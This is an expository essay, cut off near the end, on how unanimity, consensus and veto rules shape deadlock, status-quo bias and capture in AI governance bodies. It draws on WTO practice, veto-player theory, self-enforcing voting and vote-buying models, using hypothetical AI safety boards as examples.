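# Unanimity rules in AI governance bodies: deadlock, status-quo bias and capture

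## Unanimity, consensus and veto: what the rules are

Under a unanimity rule, a group can act only if every member votes for the proposal. Diplomats more often use a looser version, in which a proposal passes if no member objects. Several bodies that govern artificial intelligence (AI), and several more that researchers have proposed, use one of these rules or something close to them. The rules appeal to members because none has to live with a decision it refused. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied the drawbacks for decades. One member can stop the whole body from acting (deadlock). Existing arrangements tend to survive even when most members want to change them (status-quo bias). An outsider who wants to keep the body from acting has to win over only one member, which is a form of capture.

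How badly a given body suffers from any of this depends on its exact rule, and the word "consensus" covers several.

Suppose a ten-member board oversees safety at an AI company. One member proposes a stricter rule that would require the company to test for dangerous capabilities before every release instead of once a year. Nine members vote for the change and one votes against. The proposal passes under simple majority, which needs six votes, and under a two-thirds rule, which needs seven. Under unanimity it fails, and the company goes on testing once a year. It also fails under a non-objection rule, where the chair asks for formal objections instead of counting votes, because the tenth member objects.

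If the tenth member dislikes the change but abstains to avoid a dispute, the proposal fails under unanimity because it has only nine of the ten votes it needs. It passes under non-objection because no one objected.

### Thresholds and blocking coalitions

Under a k-of-n rule, a decision passes if at least k of the n members approve it. Unanimity is the case where k equals n. A blocking coalition is a group large enough to stop a decision. The smallest one has n − k + 1 members, because if that many withhold their votes, only k − 1 members remain to approve.

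| Rule on a board of ten | Votes needed (k) | Smallest blocking coalition | Nine for, one against | Nine for, one abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | 5 | passes | passes |
| Two-thirds | 7 | 4 | passes | passes |
| Three-quarters | 8 | 3 | passes | passes |
| Nine of ten | 9 | 2 | passes | passes |
| Unanimity | 10 | 1 | fails | fails |
| Non-objection | no count | 1 | fails | passes |

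Each extra vote required for action reduces by one the number of members needed to block it. The last column assumes that the threshold refers to all ten members. Many charters count only the members who vote, so an abstention shrinks the total. If one member abstains, nine votes out of nine satisfy a unanimity rule of this kind, which makes the rule hard to distinguish from non-objection.

A veto is one member's power to block a decision alone. Unanimity and non-objection rules give every member a veto, but a charter can also give one to only some members. In the United Nations Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it.

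Charters can also give blocking power to a subgroup. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, has a Council of 36 states. A 1994 agreement, which ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces, allows the Council to decide most questions of substance by a two-thirds majority once efforts at consensus have failed, unless a majority of any chamber (a bloc of states with similar interests) opposes the measure. Three of the chambers have four members each, so three states in one of them can block a measure that the other 33 Council members support. Under a two-thirds rule alone, blocking it would take 13 states.

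### What "consensus" means

In diplomacy, consensus usually means that nobody objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) treats a decision as consensual if no member present at the meeting formally objects. *Part XI. Section 4* of the United Nations' 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that created the Seabed Authority, defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection" and reserves it for a few matters, including amendments to that part of the treaty. The president of the Authority's Council has 14 days to find out whether anyone would object, and if so must convene a conciliation committee of up to nine members, which has another 14 days to look for a text that everyone can accept. If the committee fails, the objector can still block the decision, but the committee's report has to state the grounds of the opposition.

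Under a non-objection rule, silence counts as consent, though members may be silent for many reasons. Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki observe in *Silence in WTO* that members sometimes stay quiet on purpose to signal a position, and that the organisation's growing workload makes it hard for them to respond to everything. Some bodies use a formal silence procedure, under which a text takes effect unless someone objects before a deadline. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) concludes that WTO members could add such a procedure, along with notice periods and a process for deadlocked matters, through lower-level rules. Those rules could not change the non-objection standard, which is set in the founding agreement.

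The WTO also shows that a member can veto an agreement that would not bind it. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, describes an agreement on investment facilitation that 126 of the 166 members had negotiated and that would have bound only those who joined. In 2024 India blocked it from being added to WTO law, for reasons that had little to do with its content. Under a three-quarters rule, 126 votes would have been just enough to add it. Van den Bossche, who once chaired the WTO's Appellate Body, considers this an abuse of consensus but still defends the practice. He argues that it gives small and poor countries the same formal voice as large ones, and that governments are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against their vital interests. The treaty permits a vote on most matters when consensus fails, but members have hardly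 ever held one, so much of the WTO's unanimity is a habit they keep because they value it. Agreements like the one on investment are an exception, because the treaty allows them to be added only by consensus.

Engineers who write technical standards use "consensus" in a weaker sense. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the definition shared by the main international standards organisations: general agreement, with no "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important interest, reached through a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". According to LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, a guide to how the American laser-safety committee works, the American National Standards Institute's definition requires more than a simple majority,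 though not necessarily unanimity, and an effort to resolve every objection. Mark Nottingham, an engineer with long experience of internet standards, points out that the European Union's regulation on standardisation and an American government circular both steer standards bodies towards this kind of consensus.

On the ten-member board, the outcome under this definition would depend on who dissented and how. A member who objected once and then let the matter drop has not sustained any opposition. But if the dissenter were the only person speaking for the users of the company's models, and kept up a substantial objection, the chair would have trouble declaring consensus at nine to one. Whoever judges which interests are "important" holds considerable power.

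The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open volunteer organisation that writes many of the internet's core protocols, leaves even more to the chair's judgement under a standard it calls "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the IETF gave up on full consensus because one stubborn person could stop everything by repeating "No!" The IETF also has no membership list, so it can't sensibly hold votes. Instead, the chair looks at whether the group has answered each technical objection. Resnick gives two deliberately extreme examples. If a hundred people endorse a protocol and nobody responds to five who point out that it will congest the network, there is no consensus. But if an engineer who has lost an argument recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages in support, and none of them can add a reason when the chair asks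 for one, the chair may declare rough consensus against all hundred.

Nottingham and Resnick (2026) try to describe this practice more exactly in *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*, a draft that the IETF has not adopted. They distinguish accommodating an objection, by changing the proposal to satisfy it, from addressing it, by hearing and understanding it until it no longer blocks the decision. An objection can stop blocking the decision because the group accommodates it, the objector withdraws it, or the chair finds either that it has no bearing on the merits or that it identifies a real problem but every alternative is worse. Silence counts as assent only if nobody has contested the proposal. Otherwise, the chair must ask the dissenters whether they can live with the result. They explain in an appendix that the IETF may proceed over a well-founded objection that is still maintained,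 whereas a body applying the international definition would have to find no consensus.

So under rough consensus, the dissenter on the safety board might lose if the other nine had answered the objection and the chair judged the answer good enough. If the nine had outvoted the dissenter without replying, the proposal would fail.

Researchers who study these bodies often ignore these distinctions. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, quotes the American definition in a footnote and then models consensus as strict unanimity, with a standard passing only if every player accepts it. This is a reasonable way to keep the model tractable, but results about unanimity apply to a standards committee only to the extent that its members can in practice hold out like veto players.

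### The default outcome

The default outcome is what happens when the body fails to agree. It determines whom a veto helps, but none of these rules settles it. The old rule may stay in force, as on the safety board. An authorisation may expire, a post may fall vacant, or a company may be free to do as it likes.

Suppose a ten-member board must agree unanimously before the company releases a new model. One worried member can block the release, and a member with a financial interest in it cannot force it through alone. Now suppose the company may release any model unless the board agrees unanimously to stop it. The member with the financial interest can keep the release going even if the other nine want to stop it, and the worried member cannot block it alone. Both boards give each of their ten members a veto, and both would say they decide by unanimity.

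An expiry date has a similar effect. If permission to run a certain kind of experiment lasts a year and needs everyone's consent to renew, a single veto ends the experiments, whereas a single veto preserves them if the permission is open-ended and needs everyone's consent to revoke.

Governments deliberately reversed a consensus rule when they created the WTO. Under the earlier trade rules, a panel's ruling in a dispute took effect only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. WTO members now adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against adoption, which would have to include the country that won. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, a chapter on the procedure, credits this "negative consensus" with making WTO dispute settlement probably the most effective system of its kind in public international law.

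That verdict has not held up, because the founders still required ordinary consensus to appoint judges to the Appellate Body. If members fail to agree, the seats stay empty. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. In April 2025, by Van den Bossche's count, the United States turned down the 86th attempt to begin the process, which Colombia had put forward on behalf of 130 members. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal even though the Appellate Body can't hear the case, which leaves the panel's report unadopted and in effect restores the veto over rulings that the founders had removed.

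The 1982 seabed treaty applied the reversed rule to mining plans. If the expert commission recommended a plan and a Council member still objected after conciliation, the plan counted as approved unless the Council, excluding the states behind the application, rejected it by consensus. A state worried about damage to the sea floor would have needed every other voting member to join it in rejecting the plan.

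### Capture

Capture occurs when an interest that a body was meant to check or balance controls the body's decisions. A rule that protects against one form of capture may make another more likely.

Blocking capture means controlling enough members to stop decisions. Suppose a developer pays generous consulting fees to one member of the ten-member board, who then votes against every stricter rule. Under unanimity, that one vote is enough to block each rule, whereas under simple majority the developer would have to win over five members.

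Passing capture means controlling enough members to push decisions through. If the same developer wanted the board to certify a model that had failed its tests, it would need six members under majority rule and all ten under unanimity. Raising k by one means that passing capture takes one more member and blocking capture takes one fewer, so the choice of rule depends partly on whether wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting a proposal would do more damage. The default outcome also matters, because if the board must vote to halt a release, the developer can get what it wants by blocking the vote.

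Drafting control is influence gained by writing the text or setting the agenda, and it can work under any voting rule. An engineer from the developer might volunteer to draft the testing standard and define "dangerous capability" so that the company's current model has none. The other nine members, who have other jobs, read the definition as a technicality and raise no objection, so the developer gets its definition without buying a vote. Nottingham and Resnick address one version of this problem by saying that a chair should not rule on consensus for a document he or she wrote, and should pass the decision to another chair or a more senior official. They also leave style, phrasing and usually the naming of protocol elements to editors, who consult the group but work outside the consensus process, so editors will always have some influence over the text.

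Under rough consensus, sending a hundred colleagues to a meeting achieves little if the chair weighs arguments and ignores numbers, and a lone blocker who gives no reasons also achieves little. Anyone trying to capture the body therefore has more reason to target the chair, and the right of appeal is the main protection against this. How well this works in practice is less certain. Resnick wrote the 2014 document partly because working groups were drifting back towards letting majorities win.

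### Which rules AI bodies use

The AI bodies that rely on some form of shared consent fall into three groups. The first is cross-border negotiations and committees. Governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, whose talks continued in 2026, decide by diplomatic non-objection, so any one of them can block a text. The European committee that writes technical standards for AI drafts by consensus in the standards sense, and national standards bodies then take a weighted vote on the draft.

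Most company oversight boards can act without full agreement. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, seeks consensus but decides by majority vote if it can't reach it.

The remaining group consists of schemes, mostly unimplemented, for several companies or governments to control a powerful AI model jointly. Each party holds part of the authority needed to train, release or run the model, and in some designs this is part of a cryptographic key. Designers can set k wherever they like, and some set it equal to n, so that every party must approve. Such strict unanimity is otherwise rare among AI bodies, although a great many say they decide by consensus.

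## Formal models of deadlock and status-quo bias

One of the earliest formal arguments about unanimity supported it. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should consider each item of public spending together with the taxes that would pay for it, and approve it only if everyone agreed. As Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell*, he reasoned that if a project is worth more to the public than it costs, there must be some way of sharing the bill that leaves every group better off, so every group can vote for it. If no way of sharing the bill won everyone's vote, Wicksell took that as proof, and the only proof available, that the project was not worth its cost. He expected government to grow under this rule, because people would stop fighting useful programmes once nobody could charge them more than they had agreed to pay.

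The argument for unanimity depends on members finding the right way to split a project's cost and being honest about what the project is worth to them. Wicksell counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the threats to just taxation. Wagner (2008) recounts in *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)* that Wicksell accepted approximate unanimity, such as three-quarters or seven-eighths of the votes, as a practical compromise.

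### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a group's voting rule without knowing which issues will come up or which side of them he or she will be on. The person expects two kinds of cost. External costs come from decisions that others make against the person's wishes. They fall as the number of votes required goes up, and reach zero under unanimity, because each member can then block anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of the agreements the group never reaches. They rise with the number of votes required, most steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

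The figures below, for a board of ten, are invented but follow the shape of Buchanan and Tullock's curves. The ordinary matter might be a reporting format, and the grave one might be a power to shut down a member's business.

| Votes needed | Decision costs | Ordinary matter: external costs | Ordinary matter: total | Grave matter: external costs | Grave matter: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 30 | 38 | 100 | 108 |
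| 7 | 10 | 22 | 32 | 96 | 106 |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 28 | 90 | 104 |
| 9 | 24 | 7 | 31 | 78 | 102 |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The best rule for the ordinary matter is eight of ten. The best rule for the grave matter is unanimity, because external costs stay high until the member's own consent is required. Buchanan and Tullock have in mind decisions that redefine or confiscate property, where a person will accept a lot of bargaining to keep a veto. In the following chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that unanimity is also best when agreement takes almost no effort to reach. They see nothing special about simple majority, which would have the lowest total cost only by coincidence.

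Decision costs jump in the last row because unanimity lets any member hold out for more. If a decision needs eight votes of ten and one member demands an outrageous concession, the others can get the vote they need from someone else. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each member has a monopoly. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of towns that allow an exception to the zoning plan unless 20 per cent of nearby property owners protest. Even a stubborn owner there will hesitate to turn down compensation, for fear that too few neighbours will join the protest. If every owner had to consent, the same person could hold out for the whole value of the project.

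The group can also choose not to give a matter to the board. Suppose that having no board costs each member 50 in the table's units. For ordinary matters, the board is worth having under any threshold from six to nine, but under unanimity it costs 60, so members would do better without it. The grave matter is not worth giving to the board under any rule.

The zero in the last row does not cover every harm a member might face. A veto protects a member against the group's decisions, but not against harm that others can do without the group's consent. Buchanan and Tullock write that complete protection would require unanimous consent to private actions as well as public ones. If a board needs unanimity to halt a release, a member worried about the release lacks this protection, because their veto cannot stop it.

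They also assume that members can't predict which side they will be on, and concede that the analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are visible from the start. On a board where AI companies sit beside governments and civil-society groups, the companies know that they will usually be the ones facing new rules, so they have reason to prefer a high threshold even if it raises the sum of the two costs.

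### Veto players and the gridlock interval

Buchanan and Tullock treat deadlock as a drawback, and political scientists later worked out which policies it protects. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In his model, the winset is the set of alternatives that all the veto players prefer to the existing policy. If the winset is empty, the policy stays.

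Suppose five members regulate AI on a scale that starts at 0, meaning no regulation. Their ideal levels are 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and each prefers whichever of two levels is closer to their ideal. If a proposal fails, the existing level stays in place.

If the existing level is 4, the members at 0 and 3 oppose any increase, and the members at 5, 7 and 10 oppose any reduction. Under unanimity, or a rule that requires four of the five votes, neither side can change the level. Under simple majority, the three who want more regulation can raise it to any level below 6. At 6, the member at 5 would be no better off than at 4.

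The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no proposal can replace. Under unanimity it runs from 0 to 10, because the member at 0 opposes every increase and the member at 10 opposes every reduction. Under four-of-five it runs from 3 to 7, and under simple majority it is the single point 5. In general, if k of n members must agree and the members are ordered from lowest ideal to highest, the interval runs from the ideal of the member in position n − k + 1 to that of the member in position k.

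| Existing level | Replacements under unanimity | Replacements under four-of-five | Replacements under three-of-five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | between 1 and 5 | between 1 and 9 |
| 4 | none | none | between 4 and 6 |
| 12 | between 8 and 12 | between 2 and 12 | anything below 12 |

When change is possible, a higher voting threshold allows less of it. Change is still possible under unanimity in the bottom row, because even the board member who wants the strictest rules thinks 12 is too strict.

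It also shows how a harsh default can push members into a compromise. Suppose the board's rules lapse each year unless all five members renew them. If the default is no regulation, the member at 0 already has their ideal outcome and will block any renewal. If the default is a near-ban at level 12, all five members prefer any level between 8 and 12 to the default, so the member at 0 will accept a strict regime to avoid the near-ban.

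Tsebelis's first general claim is that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players increases, with an exception he calls absorption. Giving the board a sixth veto-holding member at 4 changes nothing, because any change that the members at 0 and 10 both accept is also acceptable to someone between them. Adding a member at 14 extends the gridlock interval to 14. A fifty-member body that requires unanimity can therefore change policy more easily than a three-member one if its members agree on most things and the three don't, though a larger body is more likely to include someone with extreme preferences.

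Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad. People who like the existing policy will like a rule that protects it, and he notes that many economists value government commitments that are hard to undo because private investors can plan around them. His main illustration is the European Union. In 1987 the Single European Act brought supermajority voting into the Council of Ministers, which had usually decided by unanimity under an informal agreement, even though voting was theoretically possible. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The timing fits the theory, but governments that gave up their vetoes to build a single market presumably wanted one already, so the voting rule can't be the only cause.

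The political scientist Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the United States Congress in his book *Pivotal Politics*. According to a summary published by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the vote that matters is the one that overrides a presidential veto or ends a filibuster (a delaying tactic in the Senate), so a simple majority often isn't enough. Gridlock can therefore persist even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

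The theory's main testable prediction is that fewer laws pass when the gridlock interval is wider. Earlier tests had not given it strong support, according to *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017). This paper separates landmark laws that engage ideological preferences from those that don't, and the results then fit the prediction. The support is modest because the division came after less favourable tests, and lawmaking in Congress differs in many ways from a treaty negotiation.

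### When technology moves and the text does not

In the example so far, a policy that nobody can change stays where it is, but a written rule's effect can change even when its text does not. Political scientists call this drift. The American Prospect gives the example of the US minimum wage, which inflation erodes for as long as Congress leaves the figure unchanged.

Suppose the five-member board requires safety tests for every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and this rule initially has a real effect of 5 on the board's scale. Developers then learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, so each year more of the dangerous ones escape testing and the rule's effect falls by one point.

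Under simple majority, the members at 5, 7 and 10 can restore the effect to 5 as soon as it drops to 4. Under four-of-five voting, the board does not act in the first two years, while the effect falls to 4 and then 3. When it reaches 2 in the third year, four members want to tighten the rule. But the member at 3 is the fourth vote and will accept only an effect below 4, so the board can't restore it to 5. Under unanimity, the effect keeps falling until it reaches 0 in the fifth year. By then four of the five members have wanted a stricter rule for three years, and the member at 0 has his or her preferred outcome without ever having made a proposal.

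Drift can also make the rule stricter in practice, if ordinary models grow so large that the same threshold catches harmless ones. The member at 10 then holds the decisive veto. If the rule's real effect reaches 12, all five members would agree to loosen it, but only to somewhere above 8. Unanimity makes the text hard to change, so which member benefits depends on whether technology makes the rule stricter or looser in practice.

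When a board can't wait for the next vote, it can let someone else adjust the rule. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, model lawmaking under drift. They find that combining supermajority voting with agency discretion can make policy much less vulnerable to outside change, although critics who consider the two features separately object to both. On the five-member board, a technical office instructed to hold the effect at 5 could lower the computing threshold every year without a vote. If overruling the office required a large majority, a few members who disliked an adjustment would also find it hard to interfere.

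Setting up the office under unanimity is harder. If everyone expects developers to become more efficient, the member at 0 will refuse, because the rule is already expected to drift to the outcome that member prefers. If the rule is as likely to drift to 10 as to 0, the same member may accept a guaranteed 5 to avoid the risk of 10. Members of a unanimous body are therefore most likely to agree on a way to update rules before they can tell who would benefit from not having one.

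Ageing can also loosen a deadlock. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* extends a standard model of lawmaking to policies that gradually lose their fit, with results that "upend the classic notion of gridlock". The five-member board shows one way this could happen. Suppose a rule with an effect of 4 has become so outdated that every member, including the member at 0, loses one point to wasted effort. All five will vote for a clean rewrite with the same effect. The drafter can also push the effect up to almost 5, because the member at 0 gains slightly more from the clean text than he or she loses from the extra strictness. Whether ageing worsens or eases deadlock depends on whether it shifts the balance between members or hurts them all.

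### Voting when nobody enforces the result

The models above assume that members carry out any vote that passes. Company boards can usually count on this because a charter or contract backs the vote, but governments often can't. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, Maggi and Morelli (2003) ask which voting rule works best when every member is free to ignore the result.

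The members of an organization face a long series of proposals for joint action, such as a common tariff, each of which works only if every member takes part. Some members gain from taking part and others lose, and each knows only its own position. They vote, and then each decides separately whether to take part.

If the group meets only once, a member that loses from the action will not take part, whatever the vote was. So the best the group can do is act only when everyone votes yes. This rule needs no enforcement, because nobody has to act against their own interest.

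If the group meets repeatedly, an outvoted member has a reason to comply, because refusing could wreck the cooperation. In the model any refusal ends it for good. The member compares the loss it avoids today, L, with the value of all future cooperation. Let U be the average gain per member from each meeting, and let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that members place on the next meeting relative to the present one. A majority rule holds only if

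L ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

Suppose there are five states, and each is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from any proposal, independently of the others. Under simple majority they act on half of the proposals, and U, each state's expected gain per proposal, is 3/16, or about 0.19. Under unanimity they act on one proposal in 32, and U is about 0.03. U is therefore six times as high under majority voting, provided that outvoted states comply. An outvoted state avoids a loss of 1 by refusing to comply, so compliance requires δ, the weight of the next meeting relative to the present one, to be at least 0.84. Below that, majority voting breaks down and unanimity is the best rule that will last.

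A compromise threshold of four-of-five doesn't help. It leaves fewer states outvoted, but each still saves 1 by refusing, and because the group acts less often, U falls to about 0.13. The required δ rises to 0.89. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule is either the threshold the group would choose if it had an enforcer or unanimity, never anything in between.

With an enforcer, the group should act if the share of members in favour is at least L/(L + G), where L is what each opponent loses and G is what each supporter gains. On a ten-member board, this requires unanimity only if an opponent loses more than nine times as much as a supporter gains, which is a demanding version of Buchanan and Tullock's exception for grave harm.

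When no one can enforce a group's decisions, unanimity is more likely to be the best available rule if members care little about the future or the stakes are high. Maggi and Morelli connect low concern for the future with unstable governments and bodies that seldom make decisions. High stakes matter because an outvoted member then gains more by refusing to comply. A group that handles both sensitive and technical issues may do best with unanimity for the sensitive ones and majority voting for the rest. The European Union does roughly this, requiring unanimity for foreign policy and using majority voting for most other business.

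Majority voting does better when members have similar interests, even though such members would rarely use their vetoes under unanimity. A group that often agrees is worth more to each member, so members have more reason to accept an occasional defeat to preserve it. As the interests of the five states converge, the δ required for majority voting falls from 0.84 towards 0.67. Being able to compensate losers also helps majority voting, and so can growth, if new members make joint action more valuable. In the model, a growing organisation may switch from unanimity to majority voting but never switches back. Maggi and Morelli point to the European Union and the International Organization for Standardization as bodies that moved in this direction. The informal agreement that kept unanimity in the Council of Ministers before 1987 doesn't fit that claim easily. It does fit the underlying logic,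 since governments declined to use a voting rule whose decisions some of them might have refused to follow.

Van den Bossche makes the same argument informally in defending consensus at the WTO, on the ground that governments are unlikely to obey majority decisions against their vital interests. But the argument has a limit in Maggi and Morelli's model. When an action works with only some members taking part and benefits only those who do, and members care little about the future, the best arrangement is to let the willing go ahead once there are enough of them. This result does not support India's veto of the WTO's investment agreement, which would have bound only the governments that joined.

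The threat of permanent collapse is the model's least realistic feature, because the other members would want to restart cooperation after a refusal. Maggi and Morelli suggest that expelling the offender would deter refusal just as well and be easier to carry out. If the others would forgive a refusal, an outvoted member has less to lose by refusing, so majority voting is harder to sustain and the case for unanimity is stronger.

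The model also treats members as equals. Maggi and Morelli suspect that with unequal members, the best rule might give vetoes only to the powerful ones, who have the least to lose if the organisation breaks up. In *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, Caro-Burnett (2020) works out a version with unequal members and finds that the best rule can be weighted voting. Under some conditions, the best rule resembles how the United Nations distributes power through seats on the Security Council.

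Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons fit the model's assumptions fairly well, since no one can force a state to give up a weapon, and states may not give one up if their rivals keep it. The assumptions do not fit a company's oversight board if the company has bound itself to obey the board. They also do not fit a scheme in which software releases an AI model once enough parties supply their parts of a key, because the release goes ahead without the cooperation of those who were outvoted. Bodies like these need another reason to require unanimity, such as how much harm a wrong approval could do.

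### Relaxing the assumptions

The gridlock interval relies on three simplifying assumptions: members know each other's preferences, proposals vary along a single scale, and members can't pay each other. Maggi and Morelli drop the first and test the effect of dropping the last, but the members in their model also vote yes or no on a proposal they can't amend.

Hidden preferences make deadlock worse. With an existing level of 12, every member prefers any level between 8 and 12 to the status quo, but the member at 0 wants 8 and the member at 10 wants 10. Each may falsely claim to accept only that figure, and the talks may stall even though an agreement is possible. The interval therefore marks the least deadlock to expect when members can't make side-payments. Buchanan and Tullock think that rational bargainers will eventually settle, because the unclaimed gain remains after every failed round.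 They see the loss as the effort wasted along the way. For a rule about a fast-moving technology, the delay also does harm, since the rule may be drifting out of date in the meantime.

Adding issues lets members trade. A member who cares mainly about testing and another who cares mainly about public reporting can each give way on the issue that matters less to them, even if they could not agree to change either one alone. But unanimity still protects existing policy more than simple majority does. In Tsebelis's example with five parties and two issues, many alternatives could defeat the existing policy under simple majority. If every member has a veto and prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal, no alternative can defeat a policy that lies in the area between their ideal points.

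Side-payments change the conclusions most. Suppose the existing level is 1, the proposal is 5, and all members value each point of distance from their ideal at the same amount of money. The members at 5, 7 and 10 each gain 4, the member at 3 gains nothing because 1 and 5 are equally far from 3, and the member at 0 loses 4. The winners' total gain of 12 is three times that loss, so with free and honest bargaining they could compensate the member at 0 and the change would pass unanimously, as Wicksell expected. If nobody enforces agreements, however, the winners might not pay. Maggi and Morelli find that compensation lets majority voting last under a wider range of conditions, but that unanimity is still the best rule when members care little enough about the future. Compensation also gives members who favour an action a reason to vote against it, in the hope of being paid.

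Even if the payment is certain to arrive, its size is undecided. The member at 0 needs at least 4 to be no worse off, and the winners would pay up to 12 to replace the old rule.

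## Formal models of capture and hold-out

Members who want a change may pay a reluctant colleague to accept it. An outside interest can also pay members to block a decision or force one through. A body's vulnerability to such payments depends partly on how many members the outside interest has to win over.

### Counting captured members

Suppose an outside interest has a 5 per cent chance of capturing any given member of a 20-member body, and that capturing one member makes it neither easier nor harder to capture another. Under unanimity, the interest can block decisions if it captures anyone at all. The chance that all 20 members escape is 0.95^20, about 36 per cent, so the chance that the interest can block is

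1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If 14 votes are enough to act, at least seven members must be captured to block a decision. The chance of that is about one in 30,000.

On these assumptions, the chance of capturing enough members to force a decision through is less than one in ten trillion when 14 of the 20 votes suffice. Requiring all 20 votes therefore adds almost nothing to the protection against passing capture, and it makes blocking capture more likely than not.

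The assumption that members are captured independently is strong, because members often share a funder, an employer or a government. Suppose seven of the 20 depend on the same funder, and the interest has a 5 per cent chance of capturing the funder and all seven with it. The chance that the interest can block a decision then rises from 0.003 per cent to 5 per cent under the 14-vote rule. Under unanimity it falls from 64 per cent to 51 per cent, because the interest has fewer independent chances to capture a member.

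Shared funders also make unanimity more useful against capture aimed at passing proposals. If 14 of the 20 members depend on the same funder, the interest has a 5 per cent chance of being able to pass whatever it likes under the 14-vote rule, but under unanimity it would also have to win over the six independent members. If all 20 depend on one funder, the voting rule makes no difference.

A designer who can't estimate such probabilities can ask instead how many captured members a rule can tolerate. Suppose f of the n members are captured. They can't force a decision through alone if k, the number of votes needed, is at least f + 1. They can't block one alone if the other n − f members are enough to act. To resist both kinds of capture, the rule must satisfy

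f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f

With seven members, two of them captured, k can be 3, 4 or 5.

| Votes needed, of seven | Honest votes the two captured members need to pass a decision | Honest members who can dissent without killing a proposal the captured members oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | the two can block alone |
| 7 | 5 | either of the two can block alone |

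Unanimity fails the second part of the condition as soon as one member is captured (f = 1), however large the body is. No threshold meets both parts if half or more of the members are captured.

Within the permitted range, four votes is probably the best choice for this body. At five, the honest members must all agree before they can act, and at three, one group of three could approve a decision while another group approves its opposite. The same count applies when members hold parts of a signing key, as in hardware schemes for joint control of AI models, except that a lost key part has the same effect as a refusal to approve.

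### What it costs to buy a decision

The discussion so far has treated capture as a matter of luck, but a buyer can choose whom to approach and what to offer. Most early models of vote buying predicted or assumed that a buyer would pay only a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) showed that paying more members can cost less in total if a rival gets the last chance to win some of them back.

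Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, give an example with seven members who vote by simple majority. A lobby that wants a change makes its offers first. A second lobby, which would pay up to 12 to keep the status quo, responds after seeing them. The members lean very slightly towards the status quo. If the first lobby pays only four members, its rival can defeat the change by winning back any one of them, so each must receive 13, for a total of 52. If it pays all seven, the rival must win back four, so any four offers only have to add up to more than 12. The first lobby can therefore pay three members 3 each and four members 4 each, for a total of 25. The offers are nearly equal because the rival would go after the cheapest members.

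Paying more than a bare majority is worthwhile only if the extra members don't much mind the change. When each member must be paid about 20 just to become indifferent, paying a bare majority is cheapest, at a total of 128.

Fehrler and Schneider had students in Zurich act as lobbies. The students bought supermajorities, and they bought fewer members when the members disliked the change more, though the number and size of their bribes often differed from the exact predictions. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) found that Groseclose and Snyder had the condition for buying only a bare majority wrong, but their reason for buying a larger majority still holds.

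The assumption that the defender of the status quo moves last is more debatable. Groseclose and Snyder argue that a proposal must be made before anyone can attack it, and that its supporters may have to stay united over several sessions. Critics see no reason why both lobbies shouldn't make their offers at once. In Fehrler and Schneider's smaller example, with three members, simultaneous offers cut the expected cost of the change from 5 to about 2.25, and the lobby that wants change still wins at least 96 per cent of the time. Much of the cost of buying change in this model therefore comes from letting the defender move last.

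A higher threshold helps the defender further, because fewer members are enough to block. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, extend the model to any voting rule and use "hurdle factor" for the ratio by which a buyer of change must outspend a defender. If members have no preferences of their own, the factor under a k-of-n rule is n/(n − k + 1). On a ten-member board it is 2 under simple majority, 3.3 when eight votes are needed, 5 when nine are needed and 10 under unanimity. Under unanimity, a developer that wanted the board to approve a dangerous model would have to outspend its opponents ten to one, as would a safety group that wanted a stricter testing rule.

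Members may have a selfish reason to want a high hurdle factor, since it raises what a buyer has to pay them. According to Le Breton and colleagues, *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) models each chamber of a legislature as choosing its own hurdle factor to attract the largest total offer.

### Paying only for decisive votes

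Often only one side has the money or organisation to buy votes. A regulated company, for example, can lobby its regulator more easily than its scattered customers can. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2007) shows that a single such buyer may be able to capture a committee for almost nothing.

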